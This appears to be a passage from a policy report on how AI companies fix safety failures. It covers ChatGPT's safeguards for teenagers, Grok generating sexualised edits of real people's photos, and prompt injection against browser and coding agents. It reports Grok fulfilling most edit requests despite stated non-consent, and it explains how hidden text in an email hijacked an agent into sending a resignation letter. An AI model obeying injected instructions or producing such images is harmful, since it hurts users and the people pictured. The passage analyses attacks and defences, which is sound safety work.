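OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). This objection has some merit if the safeguards respond to long-term patterns that a new test account cannot show. But OpenAI advertises the alerts to parents, and many of their accounts will also be new. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it reviews, and says it keeps full control over its findings.

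On 1 November Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported that OpenAI now restricts teenagers' questions about guns even when a question "appears harmless". Because the system no longer has to infer the user's intent, it should miss fewer dangerous requests, but it will also refuse some teenagers who hunt or are writing a history essay. It still has to identify which users are teenagers.

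### The people who read flagged chats

In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team of people reviews flagged chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would require about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to decide which few cases a person sees, and its mistakes limit what human review can catch.

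More reviewers would not solve every problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI staff debated whether to alert the Canadian police about a user's violent chats months before a school shooting in February 2026, in which eight people died. The company did not alert them before the attack. The software and the reviewers had both found the warning signs, and the difficulty was deciding how much evidence justified calling the police. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers set such thresholds in advance.

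### Character.AI removes the feature

Character.AI took the more drastic step of deciding to end open-ended chat for minors. Its users talk to invented characters, often for company or romance. Several families have sued over harm to their children, including the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. The company first added a separate model for teenagers, reports for parents and pop-ups with a crisis line. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

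This is a withdrawal for one group. It protects even a teenager whose distress no software would detect, because there is no long conversation in which the safeguards can weaken. OpenAI's measures for teenagers still allow long conversations and depend on detecting danger in them.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and to look things up, so they would lose more if open-ended chat were removed, and Character.AI's chief executive said that minors were less than a tenth of its users. A ban also depends on identifying minors. If OpenAI kept all teenagers off ChatGPT, as Common Sense Media wants, those who registered as adults would still use the adult version, as the test accounts did. Others might move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. An age limit would not help adults like Brooks, Rottenberg or Austin Gordon. Cole (2026) reported in *'Tell Everyone'*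 that Gordon was 40 when he died after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

### When withdrawal hurts the people it should protect

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, without notice, when it launched GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend or partner, and others had built their work around the model. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

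Those who opposed the withdrawal argued that it would hurt the users who most depended on GPT-4o. Some had few other sources of support, and losing it abruptly is dangerous for someone already close to a crisis. The objection is serious, and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of strong attachment suggests that it applies to more than a few people.

One reply is that the attachment was part of the hazard. GPT-4o's agreeable manner made it comforting but also likely to confirm a delusion, and keeping it available would have let more people become attached. This argument supports closing the model to new users more strongly than it supports cutting off existing ones. But existing users may face the greatest risk from staying, since they have the long conversations in which safeguards weaken, and that is a reason to end their access too.

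How a company withdraws a model also matters. Character.AI's shrinking time limit gave its young users a few weeks to adjust, and a developer could combine such a limit with information about where to find support. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything on how people fared after either removal of GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell whether two weeks' notice helped. Acting earlier would have been easier on everyone, because few people missed the April update, which was live for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been part of some users' lives for almost two years when OpenAI removed it.

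## Grok: limits on editing photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it on Musk's social network X or on Grok's own website or app. In December 2025 xAI gave all users a feature for generating and editing images, and people soon used it to undress strangers in photographs. xAI could easily have withdrawn such a new feature, but instead restricted it, first with a paywall and then with a block on certain edits. Each restriction left some ways of reaching the feature open.

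### The flood of images around New Year

On X, anyone could tag Grok under another person's photo and ask it to show that person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes, according to DW. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

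Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January a post on Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the admission is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI had concluded.

### The paywall

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. But there were other ways to edit images with Grok, and they took no more effort than tagging it. The Verge found that people with free accounts could still edit images on Grok's website, in its app and in the Grok tab on X. X's website also had an "Edit image" button on every picture, and users of its mobile app could open the same tool by holding a finger on the image.

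A paywall can reduce abuse, because most people won't pay for a cruel joke and those who do leave payment details that could help the police identify them. But it does not limit what subscribers can make. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that the paywall was "a blunt instrument" that did not address the root of the problem. The paywall also earns the company money from the use it is supposed to discourage. Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November, argues that the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

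### The block on revealing clothing

X announced stricter measures on 14 January (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok's public account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied worldwide and included subscribers. X also said it would stop people from generating images of real people in such clothing, both through the public account and through Grok inside X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Matthews, 2026). X did not list the jurisdictions or mention Grok's separate website in its announcement.

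A regional block lets a company comply with different laws without imposing the strictest one on everybody. This is reasonable for gambling advertisements, for example, where the people at risk are mostly the service's users. It works badly for edited photographs of real people, because the person in the photograph may live in a different country from the user. A block in a country that bans these images does not protect a woman there from a user in a country without a ban.

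The law can also be hard to turn into a setting. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, was already illegal in January, but creating one became illegal only on 6 February. It is unclear whether a block tied to illegality should have covered private requests from British users before then, and X did not explain how it had decided.

The table shows what each measure covered and what testers could still do after 14 January.

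| Route | Paywall of 9 January | Measures of 14 January | What testers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies from Grok's account on X | Subscribers only | Edits into revealing clothing blocked worldwide; generation blocked in some places | The flood of images stopped |
| Grok tab and editing tools inside X | Still free | Generation blocked in some places | Grok still undressed a male reporter |
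| Grok's website | Still free | Not mentioned | Nudity and sexual acts; in one test, no account needed |
| Grok's own app | Still free | Not mentioned | Nudity and sexual acts; a UK tester had to enter a year of birth |

Public replies did improve. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that had been tracking sexualised images from Grok, reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* that its measure for X had fallen below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall therefore probably came before the announcement, from the paywall or from changes that X had not yet made public.

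The same researchers found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X. Their lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said in WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* that they could still make "photorealistic nudity" there, and that uploading a photo and asking for a bikini worked. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the website, in Britain and the United States, to remove the clothes from pictures of two men.

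On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images and videos from Grok's image tool that seemed to show minors, and it reported them to French regulators. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity. That share alone doesn't show how many of the people were real or had not consented. In a later test, summarised in Briefly's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter could still have his own photos undressed for free on the app, the website and X, which suggests that men had less protection than women.

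### What happens when one route closes

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive edits a day, 800 through public replies and 200 through the website and app. A new measure blocks 95 per cent of those in public replies, or 760. If everyone who is blocked gives up, 240 edits a day remain. If half of the blocked requests move to the website, 620 remain, a fall of only 38 per cent. In either case, an outsider who can count only public images would see a fall of 95 per cent.

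The Grok measures are hard to judge because the large estimates all come from public posts, and nobody outside the company can count what people make privately on the website. X put its strictest limits on the public route, where everyone could see the harm.

Closing that route still did more good than a count of images would suggest, because a public reply creates the image and publishes it in one step, often where the person in the photo and their friends will see it. An image made privately does not spread until somebody shares it, but people do share them. Three teenagers in Tennessee allege in a lawsuit that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photos to make sexual images of one of the three, which then circulated online.

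### The Reuters retest

Reuters tested the new restrictions and published the results on 3 February in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the pictures belonged to friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edits.

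The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent, in the first round of tests, from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. After one reporter wrote that the man in the photo had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, Grok produced two images of him in a small bikini.

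In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a model change, a policy change or randomness, and X and xAI did not answer when asked what they had changed. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the time. That estimate assumes the requests were independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation. The mix of requests could also have affected the rate. The results are good evidence that Grok still fulfilled most such requests two weeks after the announcement, though they are weak evidence that it was improving.

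The refusals were not very reassuring either. Grok left 24 requests unfulfilled over the two rounds, but it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave no response, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different people. Some of these outcomes may have been due to safeguards and others to malfunctions.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The retest therefore covers the kind of picture that X had promised to block on Grok's public account, not the most serious material. It also doesn't contradict X's claim about that account, which no longer produced images in the same large numbers.

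### Rival chatbots refused the same requests

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and usually added a warning about consent.

The harm in the Grok case differs from those that nobody knows how to prevent reliably. The Reuters reporters stated outright that the person had not consented, so ambiguity in the request doesn't explain why a safeguard would miss it. A filter for biology has a harder task, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question.

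Requests are harder to judge if the user says nothing about consent or lies about it, since software cannot determine consent from a photograph. But a developer can avoid having to judge consent by blocking every edit that puts a real person into revealing clothing. This also blocks edits for a swimwear shop with a consenting model, or for someone who wants to see how they would look in a bikini. X accepted this drawback when it adopted such a rule for Grok's public account on 14 January. It therefore had a usable rule, and the competitors' refusals suggest that a similar one could have worked across the whole product.

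The reporters' test shows that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama could stop people who simply ask, which Grok mostly failed to do. Because the reporters made plain requests, the test doesn't show how well those products would resist someone determined to get round the safeguards. It also doesn't show how often they refuse harmless edits.

Virginia alleges that xAI's weaker controls were deliberate. According to the state's lawsuit, Grok's published system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The company also marketed a "spicy mode". No court has yet tested the claim about motive. Neglect is another possible explanation, and neither explanation implies that the problem was technically difficult. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three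 people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate.

### The company's position

When Reuters asked about the retest, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies." By November the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, was more forthcoming. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or made with AI, and said that explicit images of real people without their consent had no place on X or in Grok.

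The company mainly blames users. In a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), it said that people who tried to make such material had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had acted promptly to tighten protections designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. In July xAI sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok.

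Some users did try to get round the limits. Virginia itself alleges that people openly traded prompts for this and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. But circumvention can't explain the Reuters results or the tests in which AI Forensics and WIRED uploaded a photo and asked. Prosecuting users also comes after the harm and depends on identifying them. The US centre that collects reports of child abuse images has said that more than 90 per cent of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information.

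### What the official inquiries have produced

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January, and the Philippines blocked it too. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its new restrictions. A national block puts strong pressure on a company because it loses every user in the country, but most of that pressure disappears once the block ends. Grok still fulfilled most of the reporters' requests in the retest, so countries had reason to test the restrictions before letting it return. Authorities in Malaysia and the Philippines did not answer Reuters' questions.

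Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February it explained that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, they come from a web search, or they are pornographic, in which case the provider has to check users' ages (Ofcom, 2026). The law therefore had much the same gap as the new measures. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both X and xAI.

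Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices that it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one concrete result, which is that some accounts that had not proved their age could still see pornography on X. X corrected this when Ofcom raised it, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and had still made no finding on whether X broke the law. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

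The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok, and it responded cautiously to the new restrictions. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The investigation examines whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's features before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

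In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. The office later told Reuters that its investigation was "still very much underway". On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that X's statements in January were misleading because people could still make the images through the separate app and website. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for presenting a partial fix as a complete one.

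Under new EU rules, from 2 December 2026 a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The duty applies to the system itself, so a provider can't meet it by protecting only public posts on a social network. However, the ban covers images of intimate body parts and explicit sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures in the Reuters test may fall outside it. Enforcement will also be uneven at first. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*).

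## Prompt injection in AI agents

AI agents are systems in which a language model takes actions such as browsing websites, sending email or running code. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Developers understand the problem well, but nobody has a complete remedy. By contrast, xAI had a remedy to copy for Grok, because other companies' chatbots refused the edits it made.

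OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. Unlike someone who tries to talk a chatbot into helping with a weapon, the user here is the victim and may never see the text that caused the harm.

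### Why the database fix does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, could make the database run it, and so read or change everything stored there. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. This is a true redesign, because it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

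A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page as one stream of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model has only learned tendencies for distinguishing the recruiter's instructions from the text it is meant to assess.

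Developers can strengthen those tendencies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method called StruQ, which puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. This separation still depends on the model behaving as it was trained to, whereas a database enforces the separation itself. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction.

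### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will fully stop prompt injection the way programmers stopped SQL injection, and advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. This admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells an agent, but it also lowers what customers can expect of the company.

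Opinion had not changed much by 2026. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that no single defence is enough, and that training cannot guarantee that a model will always separate data from instructions. Anthropic still called prompt injection "a moving target" when it announced the full release of its browser agent in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

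A developer releasing an agent now has to plan for some attacks to succeed, though someone may yet build a model that enforces the boundary. David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

### What developers add around the agent

Developers train agents on attacks. OpenAI built a language model that writes a malicious text, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. The attack model has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's private reasoning, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

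Anthropic's browser agent uses two kinds of filter. Probes check each page or email for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier then checks whether each action matches the user's request. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. Checking at different points should help, but Anthropic trains both the model and its safeguards on one library of past attacks, so an attack unlike anything in the library could get past several layers at once. The NotInject test set measures how often such filters wrongly flag innocent prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

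Many agents also ask the user to confirm important actions. Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In OpenAI's example, a confirmation would probably have stopped the attack, because the user would have seen a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply. Users are less likely to notice a payment to the right supplier with the wrong account number. People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day are also likely to stop reading the requests, as they do with other warnings.

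The remaining measures limit what the agent can access. Companies can restrict Anthropic's browser agent to approved websites, though an approved site can still contain text written by strangers, such as incoming email. OpenAI recommends using its agent logged out whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts. This is more dependable than a filter, because even a hijacked agent can't send email from an account it isn't logged in to. OpenAI also advises against broad requests, such as taking "whatever action is needed" on a user's emails, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

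### Success rates for attacks on browser agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against its browser agents. The 2026 rows are for models that reason before they act. They come from system cards, the test reports that a developer publishes with a model.

| Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
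| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 2.64% | 0% |

The rows don't form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the tests. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 looks far worse than the older Opus 4.5, but it faced different attacks. When Anthropic later tried newer attacks on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 1.4 per cent in the earlier test. Anthropic had also changed how it ran and graded the test, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who relied on the 1.4 per cent figure would have badly underestimated the later risk.

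A test of coding agents shows the same problem. The security company Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, 2.68 per cent of attempts succeeded. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded 90.93 per cent of the time. With probes switched on, the rates fell to 0.39 per cent for the first version and 18.21 per cent for the stronger one.

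Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the program practises on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk being detected if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to treat 18 per cent as the everyday risk. But the lower figures aren't a safe guide either, because an attacker can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on it privately.

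The coding test also showed that one safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter diverted about 64 per cent of requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack by the stronger program occurred on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so the two models' results aren't fully comparable, but the filter still sent many requests to a model that attackers could hijack.

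Comparing companies is harder. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI used its own attacks and environments. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's report on the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connections to other services. On a shared benchmark run by Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time against Sol and 0.2 per cent against Opus 5. Those results come from Anthropic's own system card, though government institutes in Britain and the United States helped build the benchmark.

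### What a 1 per cent success rate means

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk". At that rate, an agent that meets 1,000 hostile pages would be hijacked ten times on average. If the attempts are independent, its chance of avoiding every hijack is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

| Success rate per hostile page | Expected hijacks in 1,000 pages | Chance of at least one |
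|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 112 | Practically certain |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.08% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

A result of 0 per cent can still leave some risk. None of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in the browser test succeeded, but a test of that size would show the same result about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 0.27 per cent. At that rate, nearly three in every 1,000 hostile pages would hijack the agent, on average.

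Real prompt injection attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that, when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within 30, so nearly every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. This clustering of successes protects some users and endangers others, because an email that hijacks one agent may hijack every copy of that agent that reads it.

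Most people will never encounter 1,000 hostile pages, but if a million people each encounter one in a year, an attack success rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 hijacks.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The redesign option is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and to change the agent so that this does less harm. David C cites a rule that when a model reads text from someone, it should have no more power than that person. A stranger isn't allowed to send email from a user's account, so an agent that reads strangers' emails shouldn't be either.

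That rule on its own would make an email assistant nearly useless. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent do more by dividing the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls CaMeL a strong defence. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a sales report to the address in Dana's latest email.

1. A planner model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan to find Dana's latest email, take the address from it and send the report there.
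2. The system fetches the email and gives it to a second, quarantined model, which picks out the address. This model reads untrusted text but makes no decisions.
3. The system continues with the plan. The planner never sees the email, and the original request determines how the address may affect the remaining steps.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the plan has no step for forwarding them. Like a parameterised query, this protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. The change to the product removes much of the hazard, and the language models can stay the same.

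An attacker can still supply false data. For example, the email might give the wrong address, and the agent would then follow the correct plan but send the report to the wrong person. Preventing this requires another rule, such as sending reports only to people in the user's address book.

The main drawback of separating untrusted text from privileged actions is that it can make agents less useful. A planner that must decide everything before reading anything can't handle a request such as "do what my landlord asks in today's email", because the steps depend on the email. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that the loss of usefulness can be significant and that the separation isn't practical for every task.

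*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* tested a similar division on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent using the model GPT-5 mini. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports these results:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 100% |
| Messages in a fixed format only | 14.18% |
| Separate agents with different tools only | 0.31% |
| Both | 0% |

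With separation alone, about two of 649 attacks succeeded, and separation helped far more than tidying up the messages. But the researchers selected attacks that beat the single agent, which makes the improvement look as large as possible. An attacker who knew about the new design might do better.

Where full separation is impractical, developers can set fixed limits outside the model. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends read-only access by default, network access limited to approved destinations, caps on transactions, and human approval for irreversible actions. David C adds monitoring for runs of failed actions, which can reveal attackers early because they usually need several tries.

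### Repairs that left the flaw in place

These limits are ordinary software, which developers can in principle repair completely but often don't. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 applications built on "System One" models. These models return a quick choice, score or probability instead of free text, and applications use them for tasks such as deciding whether to allow an action. The first such model appeared in September 2026.

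| Outcome by 26 November 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Repair blocked the reported attack | 755 |
| Repair works only if the application is set up correctly | 136 |
| Still exploitable after the repair | 198 |
| No sign of a repair | 270 |

Developers had therefore begun work on 1,089 of the flaws, and 18 per cent of those remained exploitable. That figure doesn't measure how often defences against prompt injection fail, because only 35 of the 1,359 flaws, less than 3 per cent, came from confusing untrusted content with instructions or evidence. Most involved leaks of private data, missing access checks, rules that the software didn't fully enforce, or too few limits on resource use. The applications were also less than eleven weeks old, so developers may since have finished some of the repairs.

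The reasons for the incomplete repairs still matter for agents. Many fixes covered only some of the routes by which data could leak, much as X's restrictions covered only some routes to Grok. In other cases the developer knew about the gap and left it. One application checked a script before approving it, but another program could swap the script before it ran. Requiring a person to approve every script would have closed the gap, but it would also have stopped the automated work the application was built to do. The developer of another application documented a flaw but left the code alone, although a safeguard was possible.

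Fixed controls can also be wrong. In a home automation application, a user asked to lock the front door and the model picked the option whose description included locking, but the surrounding code translated that choice into unlocking. An advantage of fixed controls over a language model is that developers can find and correct such mistakes if they test the code.

### Deciding what to release

A developer who can't stop every attack should first consider the worst thing a hijacked agent could do. An agent that compares prices on public pages while logged out can do little damage beyond giving a wrong answer, so training and filters may be enough. An agent that can read private files, open strangers' emails and send messages to anyone gives an attacker everything needed to steal the files. The developer can remove one of those abilities, for example by letting the agent draft messages but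 not send them.

Limiting the damage an attack can do often achieves more than improving the filter. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed, an agent meets 1,000 hostile pages, and one hijack could empty an account of £20,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hijack is about 63 per cent, so the expected loss is about £12,600. A £50 cap on the agent's total spending, which takes an afternoon to test, cuts the expected loss to about £32. To get the same result from the filter, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to about 0.00016 per cent, and confirming that rate with reasonable confidence would take about 1.9 million test attacks without a single success.

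Holding a feature back makes sense when no restriction would leave it both useful and tolerably safe. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the 11.2 per cent attack success rate of the first Claude for Chrome "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without fully reliable protection. That standard is right for an agent with free use of someone's accounts, but too strict for one whose worst mistake would be minor and reversible.

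Anthropic took a middle course, sensibly releasing its agent in stages. It began with a pilot in which users controlled access to each site and confirmed risky actions, widened access in November 2025, and released the agent to all paying customers in 2026, when at most 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against its newest models. Its decision to let a classifier approve actions by default is harder to justify, though users can switch back to approving them by hand. The classifier doesn't get tired, but its good results come from attacks that Anthropic already had. The safer default is to keep asking the user before purchases, deletions and messages to new recipients, because mistakes there are serious and confirmations would be rare enough for people to read them.

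## How to judge whether a fix is enough

Anthropic released its browser agent knowing that some attacks would still succeed. The companies in the earlier cases also had to decide how much protection was enough, usually with less evidence. Comparing the cases suggests what developers, regulators and customers should check before accepting a fix.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What people found | First fix | What it relied on | Evidence afterwards | Outcome by December 2026 |
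|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | One bad sensor reading could push the nose down | Instructions to pilots | Crews recognising the fault in time | A second crash within five months | 20-month grounding, then a redesign |
| Tesla Autopilot | Crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided | Software update with stricter attention checks | Software detecting lapses, and drivers responding | 20 crashes in updated cars; overall effect unknown | Regulator's review still open |
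| Cisapride | Fatal heart rhythms in some patients | Label changes and letters | Doctors knowing each patient's illnesses and other drugs | Share of users who should not have taken it fell about two points | General sale in the US ended |
| Chatbot errors | Confident wrong answers | Standing notice | Users checking the answers | No effect detected in two tests of ChatGPT's wording | Notice still in use |
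| Google Photos | "Gorilla" label on photos of Black people | Blocked label and search | A list of words | Label gone, but so were searches for real apes | Block still in place at the last test, in 2023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | A way past the cybersecurity filter | Withdrawal, then a new filter | A trained filter recognising the technique | Over 99% of known attempts blocked; more harmless coding blocked too | Back in service after 19 days |
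| ChatGPT flattery | An update that endorsed harmful ideas | System prompt edit, then rollback | An older version that had problems of its own | The update was gone in days; harm in long chats continued | Retraining; GPT-4o withdrawn |
| Grok | Sexualised edits of real people's photos | Paywall on public requests | Payment deterring abuse | Free routes stayed open; later limits also left gaps | Investigations and lawsuits continue |
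| Browser agents | Hidden text can hijack the agent | Training, filters and confirmations | Software or users spotting the attack | Few attacks succeed in browser tests, more in a harder coding test | On sale without a complete fix |

Most of the first fixes left the hazard in place and were meant to keep it from reaching people. They were often reasonable for the first few days, because they let the company act quickly. Relying on them became harder to defend as the weeks passed and nobody checked whether they were working.

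The cases differ most in whether anyone knew of a better fix. The 737 MAX already had a second sensor that its software could have used, and xAI could have made Grok refuse the requests that rival models refused. But nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data, so an imperfect filter is easier to excuse in a browser agent than in Grok.

Some fixes worked without a redesign. OpenAI completely rolled back its April update, and Anthropic retrained its biology filter, which then diverted far fewer requests. Each company had a specific fault to correct and could test the correction directly.

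### Was a better measure available?

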